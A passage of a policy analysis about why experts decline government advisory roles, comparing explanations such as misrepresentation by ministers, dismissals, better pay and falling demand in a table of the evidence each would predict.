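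Pay is harder to separate from misrepresentation, because either can lower the acceptance rate. But a company's offer should matter more for a full-time government job, which an expert cannot combine with a job at the company, than for a committee that meets four times a year. Fear of misrepresentation should matter most for public roles in which ministers are likely to use the expert's name, even if those roles take little time.

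Dismissals can also frighten other experts into refusing to advise. A guaranteed term of office might reassure them, but a right of reply would do little. The table below shows the pattern each explanation would produce on its own, though real data will probably show a mixture.

| Evidence | Misrepresentation | Dismissal | Better pay elsewhere | Falling demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | More, to fill the same seats | A burst, to replace those dismissed | More, to fill the same seats | Fewer |
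| Acceptance rate | Falls among exposed experts | Steady, unless others protest or fear for their posts | Falls among experts whom companies want | Steady |
| Timing | After a misleading statement | After a decision to remove someone | After salaries or job offers rise | After budget cuts or a change of policy |
| Roles most affected | Public roles in which ministers quote the expert | Posts that a minister controls | Full-time jobs | Whichever roles the government no longer wants |
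| Reasons given in confidence | Distrust of how officials will use the work | "I was removed" | Salary, computers, career | "Nobody asked me" |
| Effect of offering a right of reply | Acceptance rises | Little | Little | Little |
| Wording of advice | More cautious than the same authors' journal articles | More cautious if members fear for their posts | No clear change | No clear change |
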